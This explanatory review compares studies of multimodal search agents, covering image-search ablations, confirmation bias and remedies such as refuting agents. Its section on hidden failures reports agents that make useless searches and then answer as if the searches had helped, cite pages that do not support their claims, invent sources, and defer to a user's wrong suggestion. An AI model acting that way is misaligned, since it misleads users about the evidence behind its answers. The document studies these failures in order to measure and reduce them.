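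Making more image searches didn't guarantee a gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the most image searches of any model in the table, yet it lost 5.4 points when given the image tools. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to its inability to use the tools correctly. The two Gemini models' gains amount to only two or three questions. Kimi gained 19.5 points, though its most-used image tool was text-to-image search.

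### Taking image search away

A more direct way to measure image search is to remove it and leave everything else alone. Wu, Gao and Yang (2026), in *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search*, did this in July 2026 with four models and 200 questions from MMSearch-Plus. Each run could make up to ten tool calls. The accuracies below cover only the runs that gave an answer:

| Model | Without image search | With image search | Runs that gave an answer, with image search |
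|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 31.6% | 133 of 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6% | 36.0% | 136 of 200 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 22.5% | 175 of 200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.5% | 61.3% | 124 of 200 |

Image search raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by only 4.8 points, compared with 13.9 to 18.9 points for three other models. Wu, Gao and Yang read through the runs and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the picture before calling any tool. In those cases, an image search added no new information and used up one of the model's ten tool calls.

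Gemini 3.1 Pro still needed the picture. When the researchers replaced it with a blank white image and reran the questions, only 2 of Gemini's 75 right answers were still right, and none of the other three models' 133 were. The wording of these questions was therefore rarely enough to answer them. Gemini could skip the image search because it could recognise what the picture showed.

The comparison is less exact because it leaves out runs that gave no answer due to a crash, a refusal or the limit on calls. Each model's two accuracies therefore cover different sets of questions. Wu, Gao and Yang don't report how many runs without image search gave no answer.

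For three of the models, this can't explain all of the benefit of image search. Claude gave about 49 right answers with image search. Its accuracy without image search was 19.6%, which would mean only 39 right answers even if all 200 runs had given an answer. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave at most 25 right answers without image search and about 42 with it, while GPT-4o gave at most 17 without it and about 40 with it.

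Image search may or may not have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. With image search, 124 of its runs ended in an answer, and about 76 of those answers were right. Without it, the model would have given as many right answers if 135 runs had ended in an answer. It could easily have completed those 11 extra runs, because 76 of its runs with image search reached the limit on calls.

### Gains that cancel out

A small average change can also hide large gains and losses. *VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) contains 204 questions that require an agent to connect information from several pictures. The paper compares text search with two versions of a system that adds image search and text-to-image search. One version gave the agent written descriptions of the pictures it found, while the other showed the agent the pictures and let it crop them.

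| Model | Text search only | Pictures described in words | Pictures shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 5.9% | 6.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.3% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 12.3% | 19.1% | 22.5% |

With the picture tools, Qwen3.6-35B went from 12 right answers to 15, gaining nine and losing six. DeepSeek gained 26 and lost five. Each model attempted each question once per set-up, so some of these changes are due to chance. Even so, an average gain of 1.5 points doesn't mean the tools made no difference to Qwen's answers.

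Thirty-four of the questions require the agent to tell apart things that look almost the same. None of the 16 models answered any of them correctly without tools, but DeepSeek answered 15 correctly with all the tools. A low average over a whole test set would badly understate what search can do for such questions.

A small gain can also mean that the agent hasn't learned to use the tool. Yin and colleagues removed both image search and text-to-image search from their agent before and after training, while leaving text search and page reading in place:

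| Tools removed | Untrained, VisBrowse-Bench | Untrained, ModalSearch-Bench | Trained, VisBrowse-Bench | Trained, ModalSearch-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image search | −4.1 | −3.5 | −9.2 | −8.5 |
| Text-to-image and image search | −2.4 | −2.8 | −12.1 | −12.5 |

The untrained model did slightly better without both tools than without text-to-image search alone, so image search apparently didn't help it and may even have misled it. After training, removing image search as well lowered accuracy by another 2.9 and 4.0 points on the two test sets. The untrained model's low accuracy, under 14% on both sets, could explain a smaller drop but not an improvement.

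The benefit of image search also depends on what the agent is searching. In *InterLV-Search* (2026), removing image search caused a large drop in performance when the agent searched a limited offline collection. The drop was smaller on the open web, probably because web pages describe in words much of what their pictures show.

### When a name is not enough

Image search mostly helps an agent name what is in a picture. Suppose a collector knows that a plane is a Spitfire but not whether it is a wartime original or a modern replica. Finding more pages with "Spitfire" in the title won't help. The agent has to compare the collector's photograph with pictures of original parts, and the photograph has to show the same parts clearly.

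*Beyond Entity Recognition*, published in November 2026, measures how much a name helps with different kinds of question. All of its 30,000 questions depend on visual details, but they don't cover condition or authenticity. There are 10,000 of each of these kinds:

- Some need another picture. The user might show a photograph of an actor and ask about the clothes that the actor wore at a certain premiere.
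- Some start from a detail in the user's picture. The agent might have to find the birthplace of the person on the left in a red coat.
- Some return to the user's picture. The agent might have to look up who in a group was born in a certain city, then say what that person is wearing.

The researchers tested 21 models without search and then told them the names of the people or things involved. The names raised accuracy by about 39 points on average on questions about the user's own picture, but by about 1 point on questions that needed another picture.

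The researchers also connected one model, Qwen3.6-27B, to the web and removed one search tool at a time:

| Set-up | Needs another picture | Starts from a detail | Returns to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 41.8% | 44.6% |
| Names supplied | 53.8% | 76.5% | 84.6% |
| Exact evidence supplied | 81.6% | 89.6% | 89.0% |
| Web search with all tools | 62.2% | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Without text-to-image search | 30.8% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
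| Without image search | 56.4% | 43.8% | 45.7% |

On the two kinds of question about the user's picture, searching with all the tools added 8.9 and 6.9 points, and most of that gain disappeared without image search. But supplying the right names added 34.7 and 40.0 points, so the agent got only a small part of the benefit that perfect recognition would have brought.

Text-to-image search mattered much more for questions that needed another picture. Without it, accuracy fell to 30.8%, below the 53.2% the model scored with no search at all. The researchers don't explain why, but the agent may have found pages that didn't mention the visual detail and given up an answer it would otherwise have guessed correctly. Even small models answered about half of these questions correctly without search, so many answers must be fairly easy to guess.

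The agent did adapt its searches to the question. Text-to-image search made up 32.2% of its calls when it needed another picture and 1.9% when it started from a detail in the user's picture. The agent in *Visual-Seeker* also lost accuracy on every test set without text-to-image search, with the largest drop on VisBrowse-Bench.

*AgentVista* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the collector's question. Its 209 tasks come from real photographs and users' needs, and include repairing equipment and appraising artefacts. In one task, the agent has to match a floor across several photographs, check which room it is in, look up the product and work out the cost.

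One study tested two models with and without combined text and image search. Search alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18.2% to 26.3% but left Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 13.4%. Tools for cropping and measuring the picture, without any search, raised Claude's score to 17.2%. The study also examined errors in four models, and the most common was misidentifying something in the picture. An agent that overlooks the important detail has no basis for choosing what to search for or compare.

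### Causes and remedies

| Cause | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model already recognises the picture | Image search added 4.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.9–18.9 for three other models (Wu, Gao and Yang) | Skip image search unless the model is unsure of the name |
| The question identifies the thing in words | Text search beat whole-image search on four of five older test sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though this is indirect evidence (Zeng and colleagues) | Use text search; when building a test, check whether models can answer without the picture |
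| The web has no close copy of the picture, or the picture shows several things | Whole-image search added 10.5 points on MMSearch and 1.6 on VDR-Bench (Zeng and colleagues) | Search with crops of different sizes |
| The agent has a name but still lacks a fact | On BrowseComp-VL, image search lost 0.5 points by itself and added 3.0 to text search (Zeng and colleagues) | Follow the image search with a text search |
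| The agent stops after too few visual searches | Forcing more of them raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 16.2% to 30.0% (Zeng and colleagues) | Require several attempts on hard pictures |
| The agent uses the tools badly | Removing both picture-finding tools cost 2.4–2.8 points before training and 12.1–12.5 after it (Yin and colleagues) | Train the agent with the tools |
| Web pages describe what the picture shows | Removing image search did less harm on the open web than offline (*InterLV-Search*) | Try text search first |
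| The answer depends on appearance, not on a name | Names added about 1 point on questions that needed another picture (*Beyond Entity Recognition*) | Use text-to-image search to find pictures for comparison |
| The model misses a detail in the user's picture | Search added nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while cropping and measuring added 3.8 points (Su and colleagues) | Enlarge and inspect the picture before searching |

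## How search leads to wrong or unsupported answers

Searching can also make an agent's answers worse. The agent may look up the wrong name and accept what it finds, or give a correct answer that none of its sources support. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't reveal either problem, because the errors that searching introduces can be offset by those it corrects, and a correct answer counts the same whether or not the sources support it.

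### Everyday questions from Xiaohongshu

*NoteVQA* (September 2026) contains 252 questions from users of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese picture-sharing platform. The questions are about everyday things such as pets, plants, food and jewellery. One user asks which mushrooms in a basket are poisonous, and another asks whether a make-up palette is genuine. The researchers took the reference answers from knowledgeable users' replies.

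They tested Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, with and without search. On ten other sets of questions, including SimpleVQA, MMSearch and VDR-Bench, searching raised its accuracy by 14 to 43 points. On NoteVQA, the same search set-up raised it by only 2 points, from 35.7% to 37.7%:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 62 | 28 | 90 |
| Wrong without search | 33 | 129 | 162 |
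| Total | 95 | 157 | 252 |

Search corrected 33 errors and introduced 28, a net gain of five of the 252 questions (2.0%). The model answered each question once in each set-up, and its answers can vary from run to run, so some of the 61 changes might have happened without search. The margin of error on the gain is about 6 percentage points either way, so search could have helped moderately or done slight harm.

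The effect also varied with the kind of question. Correct answers rose from 10 to 13 out of 24 on questions about whether food had spoiled, but fell from 15 to 11 out of 29 on questions about how to do something.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

The researchers had Qwen3.5-397B read the 157 runs that ended in a wrong answer and assign a cause to each:

| Cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
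| The agent searched to confirm an early guess | 111 | 70.7% |
| The reference answer was subjective or the grading too strict | 15 | 9.6% |
| Text search covered too little | 11 | 7.0% |
| Image search was ineffective | 10 | 6.4% |
| Other errors in reasoning or carrying out the task | 6 | 3.8% |
| Moving between languages weakened the query | 4 | 2.5% |

Searching to confirm an early guess also accounted for 21 of the 28 errors that search introduced.

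In a sample run on the mushroom question, the agent decided that some brown mushrooms growing on wood might be fairy inkcaps, although none of its text results had mentioned that species. It then searched for fairy inkcaps by name, and all five results were about them. Those results couldn't show whether the photo was of fairy inkcaps, but the agent told the user that the mushrooms appeared to be that species and were technically edible. It also advised showing them to an expert.

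The figure of 111 is uncertain because the same model acted as the agent, graded the answers and chose the causes. The researchers report no human check of these causes. It is also hard to distinguish an agent that ignores contrary evidence from one that never finds any. The researchers found that only 0.12% of 1,623 text searches (2 searches) and 5.69% of 334 page visits (19 visits) returned useful evidence. They mention as a separate obstacle that evidence from Chinese online communities is hard to find.

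Those 21 calls can account for at most 21 of the 33 corrected answers, so at least 12 must have come from image search, uncounted evidence, or a better answer on the second try.

A technical fault may also have reduced the benefit of searching. In the mushroom run, two of the three pages the agent tried to read failed to load because the software had no access key for its page reader. If this happened in the scored runs too, the 2-point gain understates what the agent could do with working tools.

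The agent searched about as often in right runs as in wrong ones. Right runs averaged 6.19 text searches and 0.60 image searches, compared with 6.59 and 0.66 for wrong runs. The agent averaged 7.11 text searches when searching introduced an error and 6.91 when searching corrected one, so a limit on searches would probably have prevented about as many corrections as errors.

### How a wrong guess survives a search

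Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief instead of evidence that could refute it. In a 1960 experiment, people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" might propose 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits, and become more confident. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so proposing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake.

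*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a similar game and found that they mostly proposed numbers that fitted their own guess. A search for "Hawker Hurricane designer" has the same weakness, because it finds Sydney Camm even if the photograph shows a different plane. Looking up how a Hurricane differs from similar planes would better test whether the plane is a Hurricane.

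A second clue in the question may not expose a wrong guess about the image. An example in *Search-RSI* (2026) shows a handwritten musical score and says that the composer's work went into space on a gold-plated record in 1977. It asks how many circles the record has besides its central hole. One agent guessed that the composer was Mozart, whose music is also on the record, so the clue seemed to confirm the guess. It answered three, but the composer was Beethoven and the answer was seven. Another agent searched with the picture, identified Beethoven's manuscript, and then looked up a picture of the record. The first agent got the count wrong because it relied on memory for the record as well. Its mistake about the composer didn't affect the count, since both composers' music is on the same record.

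Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested the effect of a wrong guess in a controlled experiment with text search only. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people, so models couldn't know the answers in advance. In each of 200 collections, three documents supported the right answer and three supported a wrong one. In some runs, the user said they believed the wrong answer but weren't sure, and asked the model to check.

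This lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 points in six of the nine models with usable results. Three Claude models showed no detectable change. The other models went wrong at different stages:

- GPT-5.6 Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its queries, up from 14%. Its results included a document supporting the right answer in 21% of runs, down from 76%.
- Qwen3-Next still found such a document in 66% of runs but opened one in only 26%, down from 58%.
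- MiniMax M2.5 opened one in 68% of runs, but still gave the suggested answer in 45% of those.

The models may have been deferring to the user. When Xiao and Yu asked them to state their own guess before searching, accuracy changed by −6.0 to +9.5 points, and the only statistically significant change was one model's gain. However, the people in the test were fictional, so the models had no basis for a guess. An agent that thinks it recognises a plane may be harder to dissuade from its guess.

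The order of the results can also affect which answer a model chooses. When Xiao and Yu swapped two documents so that the one supporting the wrong answer came first, nine of ten models chose that answer more often, by 8 to 66 points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, the order had a detectable effect on only one of them. An agent that searches with a picture could be vulnerable to this because the closest-looking match often comes first and may show the wrong thing.

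Earlier searches in the wrong direction can also keep an agent from changing course. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten unproductive search steps. Qwen3-Next then switched to a productive line of search in 23.5% of runs, compared with 87% after an equally long record of neutral steps. For the other models, the difference was only 0 to 17 percentage points.

### Six kinds of hidden failure

An agent can also give a right answer for bad reasons. In an example from an earlier section, a passage about Olaf Bull seemed to confirm where Henrik Bull had died. In *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search*, Wu, Gao and Yang describe six kinds of failure that a check of the final answer can miss. The examples here are invented:

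| Failure | What the agent does | Spitfire example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the picture ("modality shortcut") | Answers from the question or from memory without properly using the picture | Names R. J. Mitchell because many questions about British fighters are about the Spitfire |
| Citing a page that doesn't support the claim ("phantom grounding") | Cites a page it found, but the page doesn't contain the fact | Cites a page about the Spitfire's engine as evidence of who designed the plane |
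| Right answer from wrong evidence | Makes a factual error on the way to the right answer | Mistakes the plane for the Supermarine S.6B, a seaplane that Mitchell also designed |
| Searching for show ("over-retrieval laundering") | Makes several useless searches, then answers from memory as if they had helped | Finds only model kits, then names Mitchell as though the results confirmed it |
| Contradicting the picture ("cross-modal contradiction") | Follows a text source that conflicts with what the picture clearly shows | Says the propeller has three blades because a page does, although four are visible |
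| Inventing a source ("provenance hallucination") | Gives an address, date or title that no tool returned | Cites a museum page that never appeared in its results |

They looked for these failures in the 800 runs with image search from the previous section. A judge model received the picture, the question, the reference answer and the full record of each run. It decided whether the answer was right and which of the six labels applied. A run could have more than one label.

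The stricter score counts an answer only if it is right and the run has none of the six labels. These results cover the runs that gave an answer:

| Model | Accuracy | Stricter score | Right answers with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3% | 54.0% | 9 of 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.0% | 34.6% | 2 of 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 28.6% | 4 of 42 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 22.3% | 1 of 40 |

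The stricter score can't be higher than accuracy, so only the size of the gap between them is informative. Across the four models, the judge found a hidden failure in 16 of 207 right answers, or about 8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the most points, partly because it had the most right answers. It lost 12% of its right answers, close to the 10% that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost.

The most common failures also differed between models. Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o failed mainly by citing pages that didn't support their claims or by contradicting the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro did both least often, but the judge most often labelled it as ignoring the picture.

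### Did the models really ignore the picture?

Ignoring the picture matters when a model needs it to answer the question, as it almost always did in Wu, Gao and Yang's test. When they replaced the picture with a blank one, as the previous section described, 206 of the 208 right answers disappeared. In the other two cases, the wording of the question contained enough information.

The label "ignoring the picture" is therefore misleading for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which skipped the image search but still used the picture. When it recognised the wrong thing, "misidentified the picture and didn't check" would be more accurate.

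The blank-picture test shows that the models needed the picture to answer correctly, but not that they read every detail properly or had good sources for the other facts.

### How much the judges agree

Two more judge models assessed 100 of the runs. One came from the same family as the original judge and the other from a different family. Wu, Gao and Yang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two judges will sometimes agree by chance:

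κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Judgement | κ, same family | κ, different family | Observed agreement, different family |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | 0.916 | 0.817 | 98% |
| Ignoring the picture | 0.260 | 0.031 | 25% |
| Citing a page that doesn't support the claim | 0.620 | 0.260 | 75% |
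| Searching for show | 0.565 | 0.301 | 66% |
| Contradicting the picture | 0.513 | 0.467 | 79% |
| Inventing a source | 0.322 | 0.322 | 96% |
| Right answer from wrong evidence | – | – | 99% |

The judges agreed well on whether an answer was right, but the judge from a different family barely agreed with the original on whether the agent had ignored the picture. They agreed on that label in 25% of runs, with a κ of 0.031, so one judge must have applied it to more than 80% of the runs and the other to fewer than 20%. The original judge probably applied it less often, since it labelled few of the right answers. With the other judge, the stricter scores could have been far lower.

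The judges agreed in 96% of runs on whether the answer contained invented sources, but mostly because both thought there were none. With so few runs judged to contain them, κ is unreliable.

This disagreement doesn't affect the accuracy figures or the blank-picture test, which depend only on whether answers are right. The claim that accuracy overstates how often agents reason soundly is also credible, because another test set, MM-BrowseComp, gives a similar result. *Struct-Searcher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 got 29.0% of its answers right on that test set but scored only 19.6% on a stricter measure, which also requires an agent to complete the key steps on a checklist.

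The 54.0% figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is much less certain. The claim that the model ignores pictures more than the other models do is also much less certain, because it depends on the label with the least agreement.

### Image search changes the kinds of error

Wu, Gao and Yang also compared the labels with and without image search. The table shows how many percentage points each failure rate changed when the agent could use it:

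| Failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the picture | −10.1 | −6.5 | −23.2 | −0.3 |
| Searching for show | −35.4 | −15.6 | −1.9 | −1.6 |
| Citing a page that doesn't support the claim | +1.8 | +16.6 | +18.9 | −2.0 |
| Contradicting the picture | +9.1 | +8.3 | +13.5 | −2.0 |

The four models in the previous section all became more accurate, but three also became more likely to contradict the picture or cite a page that didn't support their claim. One explanation is that image search gives an agent more evidence to misuse, such as a page about a similar plane.

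The rise in contradictions is better supported than the fall in "ignoring the picture", because the judge from a different model family agreed with the original judge more on contradictions than on any other common failure. The fall may partly reflect how the judge applied the label, since an agent that runs an image search appears to use the picture.

### Identifying the subject first

One remedy is to make the agent identify what is in the picture before it looks up any facts. Sun and colleagues found that their basic agent often skipped this step. In one example, it searched for a donation without knowing who was in the picture and attributed it to Eric Schmidt. With a tool that named the person first, the agent found the right year in a single text search.

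An identification step can also introduce a wrong name if Google Lens returns a lookalike. The agent still needs to compare the pictures, as in the thumbnail checks described earlier, and consider other names.

### Telling the agent to look for contrary evidence

Xiao and Yu tested two instructions on six of the models that had received a wrong suggestion. One told the model to search for evidence against its leading answer before finishing. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points:

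| Model | Effect of the wrong suggestion | Then told to seek contrary evidence | Then told to read both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Asking the model to look for contrary evidence worked better than asking it to read both sides. An agent can only open sources for answers its searches have found, and a biased query may never turn up the right answer. With the request for contrary evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol regained nearly all it had lost. GLM-5 gained more than it had lost, so the instruction must have helped GLM-5 in some other way too.

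MiniMax did worse with both instructions, although it opened documents supporting the right answer slightly more often. It mainly had trouble after opening the evidence, so sending it to find more didn't help. Developers should test such an instruction on the model they plan to use it with.

In the number game, Jhaveri and colleagues gave models two prompts that encourage people to consider alternatives. On average, the prompts raised the success rate from 42% to 56% in models that reason at length before answering. In models that answer directly, one prompt raised it from 19% to 25%, and the other lowered it to 13%. The game gives a reliable yes or no after every attempt, whereas a web search may return nothing useful.

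### Adding an agent that tries to refute the answer

A separate agent may find it easier to challenge a guess because it hasn't already spent many steps supporting it. Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FALCA*, built such a system for text search:

1. The main agent searches and proposes one or more candidate answers.
2. For each candidate, another copy of the same model starts afresh and looks for evidence against it.
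3. This copy reports whether the candidate fails, survives or remains uncertain, lists the conditions it doesn't meet, and suggests further searches.
4. The main agent drops refuted candidates and continues with the unresolved points.

In one run, the main agent proposed Alibaba. The refuting agent found that Alibaba's listing year and its finance chief's background and appointment date did not match the question. The main agent then switched to another company, VNET, which was the correct answer.

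With an untrained 4-billion-parameter model, adding the refuting agent raised the average score over five test sets from 51.8 to 55.5. The score rose 10.4 points on WideSearch but fell 2.9 on GAIA. Training the model to work this way raised the average to 64.7.

The score dropped to 52.8 when Dou and colleagues removed the refuting agent from the full system. This drop may overstate the refuting agent's value if the main agent had learned to rely on its reports. The system also uses a lot of compute, with the trained version averaging about 64 searches and 8.7 million tokens per run.

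*DeepRewind* (2026) prevents an agent from committing to conclusions too early by blocking risky ones before they influence later steps and removing those that new evidence contradicts. Compared with an existing research agent, it reduced premature conclusions by 59.1% but improved recall of the expected findings by only 3.6 points. The gain in recall rose to about 5 points when the agent started from a poor hypothesis. Many of the early conclusions it prevented might have made little difference to the final report.

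### Keeping more than one name open

Struct-Searcher, an agent that needs no extra training, also has to identify pictures, which none of those tests of contrary evidence or early conclusions involved. If a photograph could show either the Eiffel Tower or Tokyo Tower, the agent records both names as possibilities and uses image search to find evidence about each. It links each piece of evidence to the name it supports or refutes, drops refuted names, and bases its answer on the name that remains.

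Zhang and colleagues compared it with Flash-Searcher, an earlier system that works on several parts of a question at once without keeping such a record:

| Model | MM-BrowseComp, Flash-Searcher | MM-BrowseComp, Struct-Searcher | BrowseComp-VL, Flash-Searcher | BrowseComp-VL, Struct-Searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.8% | 32.7% | 47.9% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.9% | 11.3% | 35.1% | 38.3% |
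| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 4.6% | 28.1% | 31.3% |

All the changes are small gains. With GPT-5, they amount to about nine questions on MM-BrowseComp and three on BrowseComp-VL. The comparison also changes the whole workflow, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from keeping rival names.

The method still depends on the agent judging each piece of evidence correctly. If it wrongly decides that a picture rules out the Spitfire, it will drop the right name. It can also count several pages that repeat the same mistake as separate support for a wrong name.
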